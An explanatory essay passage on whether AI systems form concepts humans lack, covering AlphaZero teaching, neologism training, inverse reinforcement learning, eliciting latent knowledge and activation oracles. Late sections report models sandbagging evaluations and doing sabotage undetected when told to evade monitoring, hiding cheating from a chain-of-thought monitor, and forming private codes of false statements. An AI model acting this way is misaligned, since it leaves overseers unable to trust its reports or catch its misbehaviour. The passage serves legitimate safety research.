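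They also accept a limit on what counts as meaning. Someone might claim that a pet rock's crystals mean it is snowing, and that rocks simply have meaning in their own way. This is only an excuse unless the person can explain how the crystals serve some of the functions of meaning, such as guiding action or tracking the world.

Cappelen and Dever describe two ways to deal with alien content. People could *bridge* to it by finding a concept of their own that plays a similar part. For example, "I am in pain" does not mean the same as "ouch", but it lets someone report what the cry expresses. Or people could *integrate* the content by adopting the concept themselves, which requires a word that refers to the property itself. If "gloobish" means only "whatever makes the machine's red light flash", the speaker has learned nothing about what the machine is detecting. It is unclear what would connect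 a person's word to a machine's concept in the right way.

The birds and the patients show that people may lack a matching concept, which is enough to make the idea of unfamiliar concepts coherent, but not that people could never learn it. The clearest case for alien concepts in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense comes from the limits of human memory. A network could rely on a variable that combines ten thousand measurements and has no shorter summary. Experimenters could establish that the variable mattered by changing it and observing regular effects on the network's predictions, but no person could apply it without a computer. Davidson considered evidence from behaviour, but researchers can also intervene inside a network, so they could have good evidence for a variable that they couldn't interpret. Whether such a variable counts as a concept depends partly on how the word is defined.

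### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for concepts that are new but learnable. AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for concepts that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four of the world's leading grandmasters.

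They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning something concise that helps another player solve a task. They also assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in AlphaZero's internal state, which a linear probe could read. This would miss concepts that the network stores in a more complicated way. Their search had three main steps:

1. **Find a direction.** AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared positions along the line of play it preferred with positions along worse lines, and looked for a direction that separated them. Among the directions that worked, they chose one with small weights, most of them zero, to leave out irrelevant information.
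2. **Check that it is new.** They compared the network's internal states for AlphaZero's own games with its states for human games, and kept only directions with information found in the first set but not the second.
3. **Check that it is teachable.** They trained another AI player, which didn't know the concept, on example positions. They kept the concept if this helped the player choose the right moves in other positions.

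The researchers then turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles. In one position, most players would capture on the king's side with a rook. AlphaZero instead makes a quiet queen move to prepare to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. According to its analysis, this is the only plan that keeps an advantage. The grandmasters first tried puzzles alone, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new puzzles than in the first ones. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

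This is some of the best evidence that people can learn concepts from a machine, because the players had to apply what they had learned. But there were only four players, and they may have learned AlphaZero's general style or become used to the puzzles instead of learning the particular concepts. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would help separate these explanations.

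The study also can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are learnable, because the researchers had already discarded the ones they couldn't teach to another AI player. Schut and colleagues report that the remaining concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. They suggest that human players have fixed habits about which ideas matter in which positions, while AlphaZero applies the same ideas more freely. The grandmasters may therefore have learned when to use ideas they already had, which would be a real gain in knowledge but a fairly easy case of translation.

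### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples and did not need names for what they learned. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines will need new words to refer to each other's concepts. Existing words can describe almost anything at length, but a short word is easier to reuse and combine with others. A new word also discourages people from assuming that a machine's concept is the same as theirs. For example, if the neuron that OpenAI researchers found in their Amazon-review network is called a "sentiment" neuron, people may assume that it tracks what they mean by sentiment. A new name would remind them to check.

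Their method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary, represented by a list of numbers that starts out arbitrary. The researchers put the word into prompts, pair each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and adjust only those numbers until the model favours the preferred answers. Because the rest of the model is unchanged, it behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

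Hewitt and colleagues first used this method to convey human concepts to Google's Gemma model. One new word made Gemma much more likely to write answers of a requested length. Another encouraged varied answers, which they tested by having Gemma guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Ten random guesses would include the right number 69 per cent of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20 per cent even after 100 attempts. The word raised that chance substantially.

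A third word was meant to teach people one of the machine's concepts. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. They then used the new word in place of "good" in their requests. Gemma scored its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for "extremely" good ones, and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones. When asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. This was informative because refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers. People can learn something about a model's standards this way, but the difference in scores is modest, and nobody tested whether people had learned to use the word.

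*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, in which the researchers trained words for seven simple concepts on a newer, small version of Gemma. The team included all three of the original researchers, so this is not an independent check. They asked the model what each word meant, then replaced the word in prompts with the model's description or a suggested synonym. The table shows how far each one moved Gemma's answers on a scale where 0 is their usual state and 100 is the state of the training examples.

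| Concept | New word (%) | Gemma's description (%) | Best synonym (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| One-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The words worked well for everything except long answers. They also worked for more specific topics, such as islands, and for four out of five of these the results were close to those of the training examples. Gemma's descriptions were often effective too, although it was trained only on examples of the answers, never on a description of them. "Like" was an exception. Gemma followed the habit almost perfectly but described it badly, so a model's account of its own concept needs testing before anyone relies on it.

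An effective description may also mean something different to people. Gemma once produced "lack" as a synonym for the word that led it to give one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median answer of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such a term a *machine-only synonym*. But people already have the concept of brevity, so only the label is strange. A person might guess that "a lack answer" should leave things out.

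The researchers chose all seven concepts in the table themselves, so the results show that a new word can convey a human concept to a model, but not that people can learn a machine's concept through one. The same study trained another word on answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigned higher probability. That property is a better candidate for a machine concept, because people have no ordinary word for it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues could use the new word to steer Gemma towards such answers, while giving Gemma a few examples in the prompt generally failed. Researchers could test whether people can learn the concept too by teaching it to them with examples, as Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters. They could then show people new pairs of answers and ask them to pick the one to which Gemini assigns higher probability.

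## How differing concepts could cause harm

Suppose someone asks a warehouse robot to crush the empty boxes, meaning the ones with nothing inside, but the robot's decision depends on an internal variable that tracks whether anything is *visible* inside. This makes no difference for open boxes, so the robot handles them correctly. But it would also crush a closed box with a cat asleep in it, because the cat isn't visible.

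The argument that differing concepts are dangerous has four premises:

1. People state goals in their own concepts.
2. A system acts on its own representation of the situation.
3. The person's concepts and the system's can agree in familiar cases and part in new ones.
4. The people watching may not notice until the harm is done.

If all four are true, a system can pass every test of an instruction and later do something its user never wanted.

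### How strong the premises are

People state goals in their own concepts, but those concepts differ from person to person. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of young children, who think a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. If a child and an adult both ask a robot for fair shares of juice, they are asking for different things, and the robot cannot satisfy both.

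A planner such as V-JEPA 2's acts on its own representations, because it chooses a robot's movements by comparing the representations it predicts. But those representations may include the person's concept. Language models learn from human writing and can often predict what people mean. GPT-5 similarly matched majority opinion more closely when predicting it than when giving its own opinion. The warehouse robot could have an accurate variable for "nothing inside" and still act on "nothing visible inside". The argument therefore depends on a mismatch in the variable that controls the action, which is harder to establish than a mismatch somewhere in the network.

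There is good evidence that an AI's concepts can match human ones in familiar cases but differ in new ones. After training on videos of hands, V-JEPA 2's predictor predicted a coin in a closed hand even when someone had taken it away. Rane and colleagues cite a classifier that labelled animals as wolves because there was snow in the background. Its makers had hand-picked the training pictures to produce this fault, so it shows only that such a mismatch is possible. Rane and colleagues also attribute the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018 to software that had no concept of people crossing away from a crosswalk. This was probably part of the cause, though the safety driver was also not watching the road.

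People would notice most errors and stop a robot after the first accident. The danger is greater when the error also keeps people from seeing the evidence, or when the system searches for actions that score well by its own measure. For example, Ha and Schmidhuber's game-playing agent found movements that stopped fireballs from forming in its world model but not in the real game. A planner that compares thousands of actions is more likely than chance to pick one that scores well but isn't what the user wants.

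### Learning what people want from what they do

Nobody lists all their goals in advance, so some systems infer people's goals from their behaviour. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer records what someone did and works out which goals would make those actions sensible. The usual method assumes that the person understood the situation as the observer does.

Suppose a person walks to work by a route that takes 10 minutes, although another takes 6. An observer who assumes the person knew about the shorter route can explain the choice only by concluding that the person dislikes that route enough to walk 4 extra minutes to avoid it.

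Another observer considers that the person may never have heard of the short route. Before watching, this observer puts the probability of a strong dislike at 10 per cent and, independently, the probability of ignorance at 30 per cent. The person will take the long route if they don't know the short one (30 per cent) or if they know it and dislike it (7 per cent), which gives a total of 37 per cent. Dislike is present in 10 of those 37 percentage points, including 3 in which the person is also ignorant of the short route. After watching the person take the long route, the observer should therefore put the probability of dislike at 10/37, or about 27 per cent, and the probability of ignorance at 30/37, or about 81 per cent.

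A navigation app that inferred that a person disliked the short route would never suggest it, so the person would never hear of it and the app would never get evidence that it was wrong. An app that allowed for the possibility that the person didn't know about the route could mention it once and record what they did next.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, turned this reasoning into a general method. They call the simplified picture with which someone plans a *construal*. From a path $\zeta$, the observer infers the person's rewards $R$ and their construal $\tilde{T}$ together:

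$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\, P(R, \tilde{T})$$

In the example, $\tilde{T}$ is a map without the short route. The paper also gives a limit on how much ignoring the construal can matter. If $\Delta v$ is the difference in performance on the real task between a learner that considers construals and one that doesn't, then

$$|\Delta v| \le \frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \max_{s,a} \lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1.$$

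Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward available in one step, and $\gamma$ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. The last term is the largest difference, over all situations $s$ and actions $a$, between what the action leads to in the real world, $T$, and what the person expects it to lead to. It ranges from 0 to 2.

Rane and colleagues conclude that the risk grows quickly with the mismatch. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, so it allows for a large loss without showing that one will occur. The limit is also often too high to be informative. With $\gamma = 0.9$, total rewards can't exceed $10R_{\max}$ in size, so the totals of two learners can't differ by more than $20R_{\max}$. If the person thinks an unlocked door is locked, the disagreement is 2, and the formula gives a limit of $180R_{\max}$, nine times the largest possible difference.

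Their simulations are more direct evidence. In one example, Alice would rather have coffee at a bakery than at a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. The researchers modeled this situation with mazes containing a pink goal, a yellow goal and solid-looking blocks, some with a pale notch that people can walk through. In the hardest case, a simulated person prefers pink but ignores the notches, so reaches pink in only one maze out of three. The standard method inferred with confidence that this person preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink. The two methods did about equally well when the person understood notches.

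The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70 per cent correctly inferred the preference for pink, and in each of the other three cases at least 98 per cent were right. People's average judgements had a correlation of 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, though each correlation is based on only four points. The instructions also warned participants that notches are hard to see and that a goal may seem out of reach to someone who overlooks them. People can evidently reason about another person's construal when reminded to, but the experiment is weaker evidence that they do so unprompted.

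Alice and the observer also share the concepts of a wall, a door and a goal, and she lacks only a fact about one door. The researchers could write the two possible construals into the method by hand, but they acknowledge that real situations have countless features a person might overlook. The method would also need a different kind of list if a person's concepts divided up the situation in a way the system can't represent.

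### A reporter that answers as a person would

In the mazes, the observer knows more than the person and has to allow for it. The problem is harder when an AI system has information that people lack and they have to find out what it is. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. In some of these videos, the diamond appears safe only because a thief has put a picture of it in front of the camera.

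People could avoid these sequences if they could ask the predictor whether the diamond was still there. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine adding a *reporter*, a part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. Developers would train it on cases that people can judge with confidence. The reporter could learn to translate what the predictor represents into human terms (a *direct translator*), or to work out what a person would conclude from the video (a *human simulator*).

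| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steals the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a fake picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

If the training cases are all like the first two, both reporters answer them perfectly, so their answers give no reason to favour the honest one. If people mislabel even a few cases like the third, the human simulator fits the labels better than the honest reporter.

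Translation would be easy if the predictor had a variable for the diamond's position. It might instead record what is at every point in space, and the reporter would have to search those points for a diamond. In the hardest version, nothing in the predictor resembles a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call the task of finding the correspondence *ontology identification*. They worry more about messy internal models that match no level of description people would recognise than about future systems that represent the world mainly as atoms or strings, which they don't expect. If the diamond were a natural latent for both the predictor and people, a translation would exist, but someone would still have to find it.

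"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for a training method that would always favour the direct translator, a reporter that answers from what the AI system itself knows, and tests each candidate by seeking a counterexample. In one method, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the camera and then labels the result, since the operator knows which of perhaps a hundred software flaws they exploited. But a reporter that simulated a very thorough observer, who checked for all hundred flaws, would give the same answers. That reporter would still fail when an AI system exploited a flaw that no person understood.

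Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters, because a translator needs only a dictionary while a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. However, the dictionary grows as the predictor becomes larger and stranger, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so beyond some point the penalty would favour the simulator.

In early 2022, the researchers' organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for better ideas, and its *ELK prize results* describes the 197 proposals it received. One was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only a little. A thief might put up the fake picture a little faster in each of a series of thefts, until it goes up between two camera frames. A direct translator would report a theft every time, but a human simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe" when the trick became invisible. The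 proposal fails if small changes in the predictor's state don't correspond to small changes in the world. For instance, if the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" can reverse one.

### Later results and objections

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) turns part of this reasoning into theorems. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn, every system that is robustly good at its training task will copy the evaluator's judgements instead of reporting honestly. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training *may* still produce a system that copies its judgements, provided training does not favour some systems over others that do equally well. The second result does not rule out methods that do favour some of these systems, as the proposed penalties were meant to.

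A commenter in the online discussion *Article review discovering latent knowledge Burns Ye et al* rejects the assumption that training finds whatever fits the rewards best. The commenter argues that training strengthens the particular computations that happened to produce rewarded answers, so an honest reporter might remain honest despite some grading mistakes. This is a reasonable objection to predictions that a method will fail, but it is weaker against Christiano and colleagues, who want a method that works in the worst case and count any possible failure against it. Their counterexamples show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but they don't show how often it would fail.

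The predictor also may not always have the knowledge that the reporter is supposed to extract. Christiano and colleagues argue that it couldn't predict the video after tampering unless it represented the tampering. But once a fake picture is in place, the video is easy to predict without keeping track of the diamond. The orbit networks likewise predicted positions accurately without containing Newton's law. If the predictor never represents where the diamond went, even a perfect reporter can't extract that information from it.

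Experiments with language models are more encouraging. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work by Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose, who trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in a question. Linear probes could still recover the correct answers from the models' internal states. So a model can represent an answer it doesn't give, and people can sometimes read it. But both the wrong and the correct answers used human concepts, so the experiment didn't test whether a reporter could translate unfamiliar ones.

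*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a language model with oversight of varying quality and telling it the quality each time. In use, the model is asked to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea in its prize results, and worried that a model could learn what labels usually accompany each level of quality, and would then behave unpredictably at a level that no real evaluator had reached.

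### What a model's internal states can be made to tell

Researchers have built something close to Christiano and colleagues' reporter. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model, the oracle, trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. The researchers add those states at placeholder positions in the oracle's input, then ask a question in ordinary language. They train the oracle on questions with known answers, such as which words came next or what instructions the other model had received. This resembles training the vault's reporter on easy cases, and it leaves open how the oracle will answer when nobody knows the truth.

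A *natural-language autoencoder* can be trained without known answers. One model describes an internal state in words, and another tries to rebuild the state from the description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt state is close to the original. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the method's developers obtained readable and informative descriptions for three Claude models, including Opus 4.6. The descriptions also contained false claims about the text the model had processed, and further training did not make these claims less frequent.

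Judging descriptions by how well the state can be rebuilt from them rewards them for identifying the state, even if they are false. A fingerprint similarly identifies a person without showing their height. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a system by Chalnev whose descriptions were specific enough to pick the right state out of 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, although simple linear probes were better at classifying the same states. In an artificial setting with known facts, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that the two models consistently developed private codes, in which the describing model wrote false statements that the other model depended on to rebuild the state.

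*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an oracle may also fail to put into words a concept that a linear probe can read from the same state. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it. This problem would be worse for a variable that no human word fits, because the oracle's training questions and answers are all in human language.

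But probes don't always predict a model's behaviour better than its own answers do. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) compared the two at predicting which ingredients a model would leave out of its recipes. The best probe was right 83.8 per cent of the time, while the model's answers about what it would avoid were right 87.8 per cent of the time. A baseline that always guessed what the model usually did with each ingredient was right 77.4 per cent of the time, so neither added a great deal.

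Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this *chain of thought* for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It still concludes that developers also need ways to audit models that don't rely on the chain of thought.

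Astra's results are evidence about what a model writes, not about whether it has unfamiliar concepts, since a model can also leave an ordinary plan out of its written reasoning. However, if developers can learn less from a model's words, they depend more on reading its internal states, which unfamiliar concepts would make harder. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts feared that other companies would extend Astra's looped design, which can repeat internal processing before the model writes anything, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. They didn't claim that the design had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

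### What each remedy would guarantee

Learning a person's concepts together with their values can prevent mistakes like the one about Alice. If the system considers the correct construal, and the person's behaviour distinguishes it from the others, the system should eventually infer the right preference. This protects people whose understanding of a situation is simpler than the system's. But a robot with the wrong variable for "empty" may still misunderstand the person, because the right concept may not be among those it considers.

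In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed *concept bottleneck models*, which first estimate named features, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and then calculate an answer, such as the severity of arthritis, from those estimates alone. A doctor can correct a wrong estimate and get a new answer. But Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that the estimates can carry information their labels don't describe. An estimate of 0.71 instead of 0.70 for bone spurs could convey something unrelated to bone spurs. If the final calculation used that information, the doctor could not tell from the labels everything the answer depended on.

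*ELK contest submission route understanding through the human* proposes something similar for the vault. The predictor would have to use a reporter to translate its view of the situation into human concepts, then predict the video from that translation. A human simulator would lose information that the predictor needs, so training should favour honest translation. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that describes an imaginary room with a computer in the corner, running whatever calculation the predictor needs. The part that reasons in human terms would work out the computer's output, which would help the predictor even though the description had almost nothing to do with the real room.

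Audits guarantee less in advance, but researchers can run them on models that already exist. An audit would combine probes with interventions. Under one condition that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, inserting information about a property where it doesn't belong must make the model err in the expected way. An auditor who inserted "nothing inside" into the warehouse robot's state for a full box should see the robot try to crush it. A robot that passed would have a variable that worked as expected in the tested cases. The audit would not reveal a variable that nobody thought to look for, or show how the robot would treat a box unlike any in the test.

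Researchers could combine these remedies. An audit could test whether a bottleneck model's labels are accurate, and the joint method could use people's behaviour to suggest which concepts to audit.

### Does the inside need to match?

Some would object that matching people's behaviour is enough. People trust a colleague who uses words correctly and acts sensibly, without examining their brain. Rane and colleagues come close to this view in *Concept Alignment*, which proposes the concrete goal of communicating with AI as well as people communicate with each other. If a robot crushed only empty boxes, in every situation it could ever meet, it would hardly matter how it recognised them.

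No test covers every situation, though, and internal evidence is useful mainly for predicting behaviour in untested cases. People can make such predictions about one another partly because they have similar bodies and experiences. Rane and colleagues use an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine to show that words alone don't settle what a speaker means. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and the speaker's behaviour would fit either. The linguist can fairly safely guess "rabbit" because the speaker is human, but the same guess about an AI system has less support. Where errors are minor and easy to notice, behavioural evidence is probably enough, and an internal audit would be wasted effort. The case for an audit is much stronger when a single unforeseen error could do serious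 harm.

Imposing human concepts also has drawbacks. Human concepts are sometimes wrong. People may believe, for example, that a ball leaving a curved tube keeps curving, and a predictor limited to human concepts would make the same mistake. Even accurate human concepts may be too few. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models were about as accurate as ordinary ones, but they were tested on problems for which experts already had a good list of features. For a problem like predicting how a protein folds, a similar list might leave out much of what makes the best models accurate. Rane and colleagues agree that solutions no human would think of can be highly desirable when the aim is discovery, but they see more danger in a self-driving car that makes mistakes no human driver would make.

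Pressuring a model to use human concepts could also hide its real reasoning. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. Under strong enough pressure, the model kept cheating at coding tasks but stopped writing about it. Training that rewards a model for appearing to reason in human concepts could have the same effect on its internal states, especially if developers use the same probe to train the model and to check it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* also recommends training the model to be readable, but uses external facts as the targets, so a false reading counts as an error even if it sounds reasonable. Developers who do this could keep some probes and test cases out of training and use them only to check whether the readings still predict what the model does.
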